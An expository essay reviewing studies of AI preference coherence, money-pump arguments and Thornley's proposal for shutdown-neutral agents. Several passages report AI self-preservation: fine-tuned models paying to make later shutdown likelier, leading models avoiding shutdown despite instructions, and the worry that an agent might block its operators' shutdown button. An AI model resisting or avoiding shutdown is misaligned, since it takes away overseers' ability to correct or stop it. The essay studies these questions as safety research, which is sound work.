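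| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The full-size GPT-5.4 did worse than Mini in both columns. With reasoning, it also did slightly worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model that scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't necessarily more coherent. They suspect that Mini benefited from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, but they didn't test this.

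The scores make the models look more erratic than they are. Each curve has six steps up, and it fails if there is one small dip. If dips were independent, a score of 74.3% would mean that each step avoided a dip about 95% of the time, and 58.6% would mean about 91%. The curves mostly rose, and when a model compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 97% of the time on average. So the models could usually identify the better version, but their choices didn't always reflect this when the other option was something else.

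A completely flat curve passes the test, and Opus 4.6's average curve was unusually flat. This may have helped it by leaving fewer close decisions to get wrong. Opus 4.6 also wrote the ladders, although a different model checked them and people revised some.

### Points, threats and irrelevant options

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told the models to maximize their points. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or less computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. A sixth version had no penalty, and choosing 2 earned the model free time. Each model played each version 50 times at every level.

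Mikaelson and colleagues found meaningful coherence in only 5 of the resulting 48 combinations of model and version. Another 17 showed a weak trade-off, and 26 showed none. But in 21 of those 26, they recorded minimal change in the model's choices as the stakes rose. A model whose only goal is to maximize points should choose 3 every time, as instructed, and this would be perfectly coherent.

The highest category also requires the model's choices to change gradually. An expected-utility maximizer that always picks its best option would switch all at once, at the level where the penalty starts to outweigh the extra points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly this with deletion, switching between levels 4 and 5, and fell into the second-highest category. So 5 in 48 is a poor estimate of the share of combinations that were coherent. The 22 combinations in which choices shifted irregularly as the threat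 or reward grew are stronger evidence of inconsistency.

Buchanan and Foster tested how models react to features that shouldn't matter. In one test, they added a third investment that was worse than both of the original two, A and B, which should leave the odds of choosing A over B unchanged. On their scale, where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds, such as from 2:1 to 30:1.

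A change in the odds doesn't necessarily change the choice, since A is the more likely choice at both 2 to 1 and 30 to 1. The four axioms of expected-utility theory don't require fixed odds either. But when a model is close to indifferent, a seller might be able to change its choice by adding a bad option that nobody is supposed to choose.

In another test, both options were the same investment under different labels. Llama 3.1 70B's score implies that it gave one label about 87% of the probability, and Gemma 4 gave one label nearly all of it. Buchanan and Foster see no economic cost in this, because the investor gets the same thing either way. That is true if switching is free, but if a model's bias outweighs a small fee, someone could charge the model that fee to exchange an investment for an identical one.

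### Why the tests disagree

These studies used different options, which probably matters a lot. Two numbers describing an investment are easier to compare consistently than a change in government policy and a better generator. With reasoning on, the models in *Incoherent Values?* scored 89% on average for outcomes about life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom.

The studies also differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Buchanan and Foster required an immediate one-letter answer, and Mikaelson and colleagues required a single digit. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's ladder score by 17 percentage points, so a test without it may underestimate how consistent the same model would be as a working agent.

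Even with the same model and the same answers, the definitions can give different results. Imagine a model that ignores the options and always picks whichever comes first:

| Study | Result for a model that always picks the first option |
|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | No preference between any two outcomes |
| Wang and colleagues | A cycle in about 25% of sets of three |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 100% on the main score, because every curve is flat |
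| Mikaelson and colleagues | No trade-off |
| Buchanan and Foster | Failure when the options are identical, but a correction removes the bias from the test for cycles |

The same habit can therefore look like indifference, incoherence or perfect consistency. Some of the studies have extra checks that would catch this. For example, Ajayi and colleagues also test whether better versions win more often, which they wouldn't with this imaginary model. But the example shows that a cycle rate below 1% and a ladder score of 58.6% can both be right, because the cycle rate measures whether a model can rank a fixed list, while the ladder score measures whether the ranking holds after every small change to one of the items.

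The second is more relevant to exploitation, because a seller can choose the wording, order and quality of what is on offer and keep trying new versions until one works.

### Forecasts that don't add up

The equivalent problem for beliefs is contradictory probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures the contradiction by how much an arbitrageur could gain from a model's forecasts.

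Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance that a bill will pass and, when asked separately, a 70% chance that it won't. These are the same numbers as in the earlier Dutch book on a coin. Suppose also that a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened, in pounds. An arbitrageur can replace the two forecasts with 44.5% and 55.5% and collect the improvement in the score:

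gain if the bill passes = ln(0.445/0.60) + ln(0.445/0.30) ≈ £0.095

gain if it fails = ln(0.555/0.40) + ln(0.555/0.70) ≈ £0.095

The arbitrageur makes about 9.5p either way. For any pair of forecasts, a for the event and b for its opposite, the largest guaranteed gain is:

gain = −2 × ln[√(a × (1 − b)) + √((1 − a) × b)]

This is zero when a and b add up to 100%. In the coin example, the person selling tickets made 30p from the same inconsistency because the victim paid full price for both. Under the scoring rule, the arbitrageur gains less with each further correction and stops when no further gain is guaranteed.

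The same calculation can repair the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues describe a program called ArbitrageForecaster that queries a model about an event and related events, calculates what the arbitrageur would do, and reports the arbitrageur's probabilities instead of the model's. In the example, it would put the chance of the bill passing at 44.5%.

This correction doesn't guarantee consistency. If someone asks the program whether the bill will fail, it also asks the model whether it is false that the bill will fail. The model may answer 64%, although it answered 60% to the simpler wording. The program would then put the chance of failure at 53.4%, and its two answers would add up to 97.9%, which is much closer to 100% than the earlier 130% but still inconsistent. Paleka and colleagues therefore also study a version that applies the correction repeatedly. When the program runs several kinds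 of check in sequence, it has to weight them so that the last one doesn't have too much influence.

This shows that a model's inconsistencies can be repaired without anyone exploiting them. The developer looks for them as an arbitrageur would, but nobody loses money. This requires asking the model extra questions, however, and consistent forecasts can still be bad, since a forecaster that answers 50% to every question would pass this check.

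### Whether errors become less systematic on longer tasks

An agent with consistent preferences can still act inconsistently if it makes different mistakes each time it tries something. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, that advanced AI will typically fail this way. Under this hypothesis, failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

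*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested models' consistency by giving them the same task many times and splitting their errors into bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other.

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the right price for a metal cube is £100. An agent that always quotes £90 has a squared error of 10² = 100, all of it from bias, so its error incoherence is 0. Another agent quotes £85 half the time and £105 the other half. Its average quote is £95, so its squared bias is 25 and its variance is 100. Its error incoherence is therefore 100/125, or 80%.

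Error incoherence is different from violating the axioms of expected-utility theory. The coffee drinker makes the same three bad swaps every time, so their error incoherence is 0 even though their preferences form a cycle. An agent with coherent preferences that makes random arithmetic errors could score close to 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software bugs, and questions about AI safety. In every case, error incoherence was higher on tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those tasks are usually harder, which could explain the result, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same task. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

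The results for model size were mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more systematic. On the hardest questions, their errors were as incoherent as smaller models' or more so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

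Combining several attempts reduces variance but not bias. If the second pricing agent averaged four independent quotes, its variance would fall from 100 to 25, and its error incoherence from 80% to 50%. With 16 quotes, error incoherence would fall to 20%. Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they combined o4-mini's answers to science questions. But averaging helps little once an agent has sent the money.

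### The dispute over the hot mess results

The LessWrong writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the paper's measure, error incoherence, has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with very small variance and even smaller bias would score high on error incoherence although it almost never failed, while a broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also says that in most of the paper's experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' errors, and that the paper doesn't justify conclusions about superintelligent AI.

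The coding results show how serious the first objection is. For each software bug, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If a model passes a test with probability p, then:

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p × (1 − p)

error incoherence = p × (1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error incoherence equals the pass rate. If a model improves from passing 10% of the time to 90%, its error incoherence rises ninefold, even though it fails one-ninth as often. The measure can still describe the remaining failures, but a rise in it doesn't mean the model has become less competent.

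Sohl-Dickstein, who is also an author of the paper, replied by apologizing for sloppy parts of the accompanying blog post, which he and his co-authors revised to clarify that they measured only the make-up of errors. He defended the paper itself, arguing that developers work hard to reduce errors overall, but this doesn't determine which kind will remain. If a model's rare failures are mostly variance, its copies are less likely to pursue the same unwanted goal as each other, and a single copy is less likely to pursue the same one over time. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, and the relationship with task length as their most robust finding.

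Critics have also questioned how to interpret that finding. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems with different causes and fixes. Comparing attempts at the same task rules out task difficulty as an explanation, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a model that gets confused early may reason for longer as a result.

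RobertM is right that we can't judge how dangerous a system is from a ratio, and Sohl-Dickstein is right that the kind of error matters as well as the amount. The link with task length seems real for the models tested, but the researchers did this work in the summer of 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced those. The experiments also needed tasks with a known correct result, so we can learn little from them about an agent with open-ended goals.

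Erratic mistakes make an agent harder to exploit, but not necessarily by much. Suppose the coffee drinker accepted only one in ten penny swaps. An exploiter would need about ten offers per sale, and would still profit if each offer cost less than a tenth of a penny. Sending a message to an AI agent can cost very little, so unpredictability may not protect the agent much unless it also stops dealing with people who keep making bad offers.

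### What could have made larger models more consistent

Several of these studies find that more capable models are more consistent in at least some ways. This fits the money-pump forecast, but it also fits many other explanations. None of the studies included an exploiter, and no model lost anything by answering inconsistently, so the correlation between capability and consistency can't show that exploitation produced either one.

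More capable models may be more consistent simply because they interpret the questions more accurately. They are less likely to pick an option because of its position, and they are more decisive, which reduces the number of preference cycles even if the underlying ranking is no better. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggest that this is because developers train them on much of the same data. If that data contains fairly consistent opinions, a model that learns it more accurately will sound more consistent, whether or not anyone would trade with it.

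Developers can also change preferences directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a particular attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude, without anyone exploiting the old one. In the ladder test, GLM-4.5 scored 10.1% before its later training and 79.5% after it. Part of this difference may come from the method, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the earlier version from its internal probabilities and the later one from its actual answers.

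There is even less evidence that models repaired their own preferences, as Omohundro expected self-improving systems to do. The models in these studies only answered questions and could not edit their preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about futures in which a model's preferences had reversed, larger models were more opposed to bigger changes. The questions were hypothetical, but the answers fit Bales's point that an agent may want to keep its preferences, even inconsistent ones.

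In the ladder test, models were most consistent about life and species, ahead of personal finances. If exploitation were the main cause of their consistency, we would expect them to be most consistent about things that people buy and sell. This result is weak evidence against that explanation, because only four ladders were about life and species, and their right answers may have been more obvious.

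A better test would adapt Chu and Chu's experiment with bets. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same trades, run a money pump on only one of them, and penalize that copy for its losses during training. They could then look for preference cycles among goods that neither copy had traded. If the exploited copy were also more consistent about those goods, that would be evidence that exploitation can make a model more coherent in general. If it had only learned to refuse that particular pump, its other inconsistencies would remain.

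## Incomplete preferences: an AI design that depends on surviving the pressure

Some safety researchers want AI agents to keep incomplete preferences. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when people shut them down, which violates completeness, the axiom that requires a ranking of every pair of options. If money pumps forced capable agents to complete their preferences, the design would stop working just as agents became capable enough to make it necessary.

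Suppose an agent is analysing data, and its operators may shut it down after 50,000 or 100,000 steps. Thornley calls each possible life of the agent a trajectory. Under the proposal, the agent prefers a 50,000-step life with a good analysis to a 50,000-step life with a bad one, and likewise for 100,000 steps. But it has no preference between any 50,000-step life and any 100,000-step life, however good or bad the analysis. Thornley calls this pattern Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

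The design is meant as a safeguard in case the agent's other goals turn out wrong. For example, an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible should still let people shut it down if it doesn't care how long it has to make them.

### Gaps and ties

Indifference would be too fragile to keep an agent neutral about shutdown. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short life in which it produces an analysis scoring 5 and a long life in which its analysis scores 9. If the long life's score rises to 9.1, the agent prefers the long life and has a reason to resist shutdown. If the short life's score rises instead, it has a reason to seek shutdown. It stays neutral only when the two lives are exactly tied, which will almost never happen.

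Thornley illustrates the alternative with ice cream. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No utilities fit these choices, because pistachio would have to tie with both kinds of mint, and then the two kinds of mint would have to tie with each other.

This person has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. To tell a gap from indifference, we can improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. If the person is indifferent, adding a few chocolate chips to the mint should make them choose it every time. If they have a gap, they may keep choosing at random.

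Most people's gaps disappear when one option becomes sufficiently better or worse. For example, Thornley would choose pistachio every time if the mint contained raisins. But no improvement or worsening, however large, gives a POST agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

Outside a simple example, an agent can rarely choose its shutdown time, but it may be able to change the odds. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent maximize expected utility while ignoring how its choices affect the probability of each shutdown time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, test this with questions like the following. A model is writing a summary of a legal case, and it can spend some of its time on a script that makes early shutdown less likely:

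| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Chance of early shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 | 9 | 65% | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 | 7 | 25% | 5.50 |

A model that maximizes its average score writes the script. A neutral model doesn't, because the script costs it 2 points whenever shutdown comes.

### The pump for completeness

Suppose the data-analysing agent can choose between three endings:

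- A: shutdown after 50,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 5
- A-minus: shutdown after 50,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 3
- B: shutdown after 100,000 steps, with an analysis scoring 9

The agent prefers A to A-minus, and has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A, and someone offers to trade it B for A. It may accept. They then offer A-minus for B, and it may accept that too. If it makes both trades, it has lost 2 points when it could have kept A.

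The pump works more slowly on this agent than on the coffee drinker because this agent's preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Suppose A-minus is A with a penny missing, and the agent flips a fair coin whenever it has no preference. An exploiter who repeats each offer until the agent accepts needs four offers per penny on average, compared with one for the coffee drinker. But the exploiter can continue until the agent runs out of pennies, because no loss is big enough to make a POST agent prefer to refuse these swaps.

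Thornley replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When it swaps A for B, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent refuses it and keeps B. It doesn't have to change or override any preference, because it had none between B and A-minus.

The policy could still leave the agent worse off if it sometimes made the agent take an option it liked less. Thornley shows that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose it has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If both were worse than A, it would have foreseen this and kept A, so at least one of them is not worse. Say B is worse than A, so the policy requires C. The agent can't prefer B to C, because then C would also be worse than A, and we have already ruled out both being worse.

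An agent with incomplete preferences may do worse than it could have if it doesn't know which offers are coming. But an agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice when a surprise offer arrives, so the problem is the agent's lack of information rather than its incomplete preferences.

The policy is a way of making a plan and sticking to it. Gustafsson rejects this as a defence of someone's rationality, but Thornley answers that a designer only needs to be able to train the agent to stick to a plan.

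Thornley had complained more broadly in 2023 that writers on AI often appeal to "coherence theorems" that don't exist. These theorems are supposed to prove that any agent that doesn't act as an expected-utility maximizer is liable to choose something worse than it could have had. Dutch-book results come closest, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding such choices with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

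This makes completeness more important than its listing as one of four axioms suggests. If an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, the careful arguments for the other axioms don't apply to it as they stand. But the coffee drinker would still lose 3 pence a round to a simple pump, whether or not they can compare every other drink.

### Petersen's proofs

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results for a similar rule. At each choice, the agent considers the plans that its preferences allow and rules out any that were worse than another such plan available earlier. Petersen shows that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when it is uncertain about what will happen. The results don't help the coffee drinker, because the proofs don't cover cycles that contain a strict preference.

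The rule might protect the agent only by slowly filling in the gaps in its preferences. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B, and someone then unexpectedly offers it A-minus. It will keep B every time, just as if it preferred B to A-minus. Petersen calls this kind of effect trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen if the agent foresees its options or if no new ones appear.

When new options do appear unexpectedly, trammelling is possible but limited. Petersen divides the options into groups, so that the agent can compare any two options within a group but no two from different groups. However many choices the agent faces, at least as many options stay open as there are groups. For a POST agent, each shutdown time forms a group, so with two possible shutdown times, at least two options stay open.

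Petersen acknowledges that the claim about options the agent foresees rests on a conceptual argument rather than a proof, and that the analysis leaves out cases that combine surprise options with chance events.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, raises a more basic objection. On Wentworth's reading, an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. It might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then actively stop its operators from pressing it, even though it could have picked a different plan.

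Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, since the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. But Petersen agrees that the rule doesn't by itself make an agent accept shutdown, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal for that. The proofs therefore answer the worry about money pumps, but we need separate evidence that an agent with these preferences would let people turn it off.

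### A market without a utility function

Wentworth once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, and his main example was a market. Suppose Alice would trade up to 3 packs of tea for a pack of coffee, and Bob would trade up to 3 packs of coffee for a pack of tea. Together they own 100 packs of each. An outsider offers them 1 pack of coffee for 2 packs of tea.

| Alice owns | Bob owns | What happens |
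|---|---|---|
| 100 coffee, 90 tea | 10 tea | Alice accepts |
| 10 coffee | 90 coffee, 100 tea | Nobody accepts |

The market owns the same goods in both cases, but it accepts the offer in one and refuses it in the other. It isn't indifferent either, because in the first case Alice would still accept if the price rose to two and a half packs of tea. So no utility function over the market's total goods can describe its choices.

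Nobody can run a money pump on this market, because each trader only accepts trades that leave them better off. A series of such trades can't leave both traders with what they started with, minus one pack.

One reply is that the market has preferences about who owns what, not just about totals, but such a market can still miss a sure gain. Suppose the outsider makes two offers. In one, Alice gives up 1 coffee and Bob receives 2 tea. In the other, Alice receives 2 coffee and Bob gives up 1 tea. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they had agreed to accept both, each would have gained a pack.

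The AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth that capable traders would make agreements like this. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) extends the argument to any agent with gaps in its preferences, using the example of two friends, John and David, who must share a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy best and John likes it least. They get random offers to change the topping, and each can veto any change he dislikes. John therefore blocks a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks a change from anchovy to pepperoni.

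They could do better by each giving up his veto some of the time. In the table, the utilities are Wentworth and Lorell's and the probabilities are invented:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Chance with vetoes | Chance with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 30% | 40% |

David's average utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0. The contract has to balance the two concessions. If David gave way so often that the chances became 25% mushroom, 25% anchovy and 50% pepperoni, John's average would rise to 2.25 but David's would fall to 2.0, so David wouldn't sign.

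Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can make the same bargain with itself. It can commit to filling the gaps at random, with probabilities chosen so that the only overall change is from worse options to better ones. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences, which would be a problem for Thornley's design.

Nobody exploits anyone in this argument. A third party could arrange the contract for a fee, but David and John would still come out ahead.

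### Who would notice the missed gain

Thornley objects that David and John miss out only because they don't look ahead. An agent that foresaw both changes would accept anchovy to get pepperoni later, and could do so without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it could have had pepperoni, so it has no reason to change.

However, a developer or a training process might detect the missed gain. Wentworth and Lorell mention this possibility themselves, and Thornley accepts that a far-sighted developer might sometimes benefit from completing a short-sighted agent's preferences. But the benefit depends on which offers the developer expects.

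Suppose a short-sighted agent has a preference gap between A and B. There is a 60% chance that choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, and a 40% chance that choosing A would instead lead to an offer of an improved B. An agent that could foresee the offer would never miss an improvement, but a short-sighted agent that chooses at random misses one half the time. If the developer makes it always choose B, it misses one 40% of the time. If the two cases are equally likely, a fixed choice does no better than a random one.

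Thornley is right that foresight is the better fix when it is available. But developers often train cheap, short-sighted systems and judge them by results over many runs. Under those conditions, completing preferences can improve results. The gain may be small, as in this example, but it doesn't depend on anyone trying to exploit the system.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds, at least for his purpose. He wants to model how advanced AI will behave, while he takes Thornley to be asking whether it will actually decide by maximizing expected utility. He doesn't develop the point, but one version of it seems plausible. An agent that refuses A-minus and keeps B behaves just like an agent that prefers B, so a model that assumes complete preferences may predict it well enough over a single series of trades. The model would do worse over many separate runs, because an agent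 with incomplete preferences sometimes chooses A and sometimes B, even after one of them has been improved.

### Training agents not to care

Ordinary training tends to produce complete preferences regardless of money-pump arguments. In the standard mathematical setting for training by reward, at least one best policy takes the same action every time it faces the same situation, so an agent doesn't need to choose at random. Thornley's method changes the reward to make random choice worthwhile.

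The agent goes through the same task many times without remembering its earlier runs. Its reward on each run is its score divided by the best possible score for the shutdown time it chose, multiplied by a factor that falls the more often it has already chosen that time. Suppose the factor is multiplied by 0.9 for each choice above an even split and divided by 0.9 for each choice below it. If the agent has chosen the long life in five of its first six runs, two more than an even split, another long life would earn 0.9² = 81% of the usual reward, while a short one would earn 1/0.9² = 123%. Because the agent can't remember what it has chosen, it does best by randomizing.

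Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using very simple agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. The agents learned to choose between shutdown times at random while still collecting coins effectively.

Cullen and colleagues repeated the experiment with neural networks trained using two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested the networks on new grids. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, where the agent always chooses the same shutdown time, to 1, where it splits its choices evenly between shutdown times. They measured usefulness as the agent's score divided by the best possible score for the shutdown time it chose.

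| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, Thornley's reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, Thornley's reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A steady 79:21 split would score about 0.75. The rise in usefulness surprised the researchers. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the grids they had trained on, so the randomness may have kept the other agents from memorizing those grids.

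The evidence on language models is weaker than it first looked. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported near-maximum neutrality for a language model they had fine-tuned. They later found that some of these results were partly due to the order of the options, a position bias that also complicates tests for preference cycles. In October they published new experiments that used larger models, randomized the order of the options and let the models reason before answering.

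The new experiments used four open models and 2,048 training questions. Most questions asked a model to choose between earlier and later shutdown and between better and worse work. On 500 questions about unfamiliar kinds of task, neutrality ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 with Thornley's reward, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 with an ordinary reward. A model equally likely to choose either shutdown time would have scored only about 0.90, because the researchers sampled just eight answers per question. The models almost always chose the better work available for the shutdown time they picked.

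The harder test was whether the models would also stop paying to influence shutdown, as in the legal summary example. Training had not included any questions with uncertain shutdown times. The table gives the share of answers in which each model paid to make later shutdown more likely. In the small-gain test, doing so raised the average score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points:

| Model | Ordinary reward | Thornley's reward | Ordinary reward, small gains | Thornley's reward, small gains |
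|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A neutral agent should never show this behaviour. Thornley's method reduced it in all four models, but on the main test each model still showed it about two-thirds of the time or more. The results of the small-gain test are more encouraging, although the researchers added that test after noticing that the method worked best when the gain was small.

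Greater randomness in the models' answers could explain some of the fall, since it pulls any rate towards 50%. But it can't explain why the rates for Qwen and Granite fell below 50% on small gains. The models also still took at least 95% of the chances to influence shutdown when doing so raised their score for one shutdown time and didn't lower it for the other.

Each of these questions asked for a single decision, so the results don't show whether the models would follow the policy that blocks the money pump. The training doesn't obviously teach that policy. The policy requires an agent to remember what it has turned down, while the training works by keeping the agent from remembering its earlier runs. An agent could do both by remembering offers within a task and forgetting them between tasks, but someone would have to test this.

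### What neutrality costs

Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of a longer life. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this hides a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short life or 2 in a long one. An ordinary agent collects 2 coins, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 1.5 and still receives the maximum usefulness score. If the long life offers 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5 and the ordinary agent collects 100.

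Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit. As a share, though, an agent that chooses evenly between two shutdown times can lose at most half. The loss is also smaller when the agent can only shift the odds of shutdown. In the legal summary example, the neutral choice scores 5.10, 7% less than 5.50. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to test.

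### If exploitation is expensive

Exploiters are probably a minor threat to Thornley's design. An exploiter must make four offers to gain a penny, so it loses money if each offer costs it more than a quarter of a penny. If offers cost less than that, the agent can keep the exploiter from gaining anything by adopting the blocking policy, which requires little more than a list of the options the agent has turned down.

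The pump would also be hard to set up. The agent must be certain when each option would lead to its shutdown, and those times must differ. In most real situations, every option leaves some chance of both early and late shutdown, and Thornley's rule ranks all the options there. An exploiter would have to control when the agent shuts down, which its operators normally decide.

The agent has little reason to fill the gaps in its preferences itself, since an agent that doesn't care how long it runs wouldn't give anything up to start caring. It might still build other agents that do care. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team member concedes that POST doesn't rule this out. But the easiest agent to build is an exact copy, which would also be neutral, and a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions from its operators.

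The developer has a stronger motive to replace neutrality with a preference for the highest average score. Doing so would raise the legal summary's result by about 8% whether or not there were any exploiters, so making exploitation more expensive would not weaken this motive. This change is also easy to make. The four language models strongly favoured one shutdown time before any fine-tuning, and Qwen's neutrality fell from 0.23 to 0.03 with the ordinary reward.

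Developers may accept lower scores if they can't keep control with a smaller sacrifice. Thorstad doubts that the problem is serious enough to justify the sacrifice, and discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models usually avoided a shutdown that would have interrupted their work. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of avoidance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate test at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated shutdown avoidance in all three models tested. However, these are older models that had little at stake, and instructions work only on agents willing to follow them, whereas Thornley's design is meant for agents that aren't.

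## From consistent choices to goal-directed behaviour

Thornley designed POST for AI systems that have goals and that people might need to interrupt, but money-pump arguments don't show that an AI will have goals. At most, they show that its choices will fit some utility function. The forecast about AI also depends on those choices amounting to goal-directed behaviour, which means acting across varied situations to bring about particular outcomes. For example, an agent whose goal is to keep a warehouse full will order stock, mend the roof, and find another supplier if the first goes out of business.

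### A utility function for twitching

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that fitting a utility function tells us nothing about goals, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function. To construct one, start with the agent's policy, meaning the rule for what it would do after any possible history. Then define:

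utility of action a after history h = 1 if the policy would choose a after h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a robot twitches left or right ten times, following a list made by flipping a coin. We can define a utility function that gives this sequence of twitches a score of 10 and every other sequence 9 or less. We can do the same for any of the 1,024 possible sequences. The robot therefore counts as an expected-utility maximizer, although it isn't trying to achieve anything.

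The construction needs a small repair if the robot can be switched off. If the third action on its list is to switch itself off, obeying ends the run with a score of 3. A maximizer could do something else at that step, lose one point, and collect seven more from the remaining steps, for a total of 9. A commenter who had worked on an earlier version of the construction pointed this out. The repair gives the robot no points for the rest of the run once it departs from the list, so disobeying at the third step leaves it with 2 points instead of 3.

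Shah's two other examples are an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A" and one whose response to every possible history was drawn at random. Nobody can exploit these agents in any particular way. It's hard even to say what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since it doesn't seem to have preferences.

One could object that such agents aren't intelligent. Shah replies that an agent could in principle predict the future very accurately and know how to change it, but never use that knowledge when it acts. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about AI developers, and the money-pump argument was supposed to work without such facts. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents, but he denies that coherence theorems are a reason to expect this.

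### Paying for the right cup at the right time

The same method makes the coffee drinker coherent, even though they paid a penny for each of three swaps and ended up with the cup they started with. Bales explains a similar cycle, with an apple, a banana and a carrot, by letting the agent's utilities depend on the time. Suppose the coffee drinker gets 10p worth of satisfaction each time from holding a cup with three lumps after the first offer, two after the second and one after the third, and none from any other cup at those times.

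| Swaps accepted | Lumps after each offer | Value of the cups | Paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1 | 10p | 0p | 10p |
| The first | 3, 3, 3 | 10p | 1p | 9p |
| The first two | 3, 2, 2 | 20p | 2p | 18p |
| All three | 3, 2, 1 | 30p | 3p | 27p |

Accepting all three swaps is now the best plan, and the 3 pence buys something the drinker wants. People often want a sequence that ends where it began, even if this sounds contrived for coffee. Grace gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. That person hasn't been money-pumped, because they wanted the trip.

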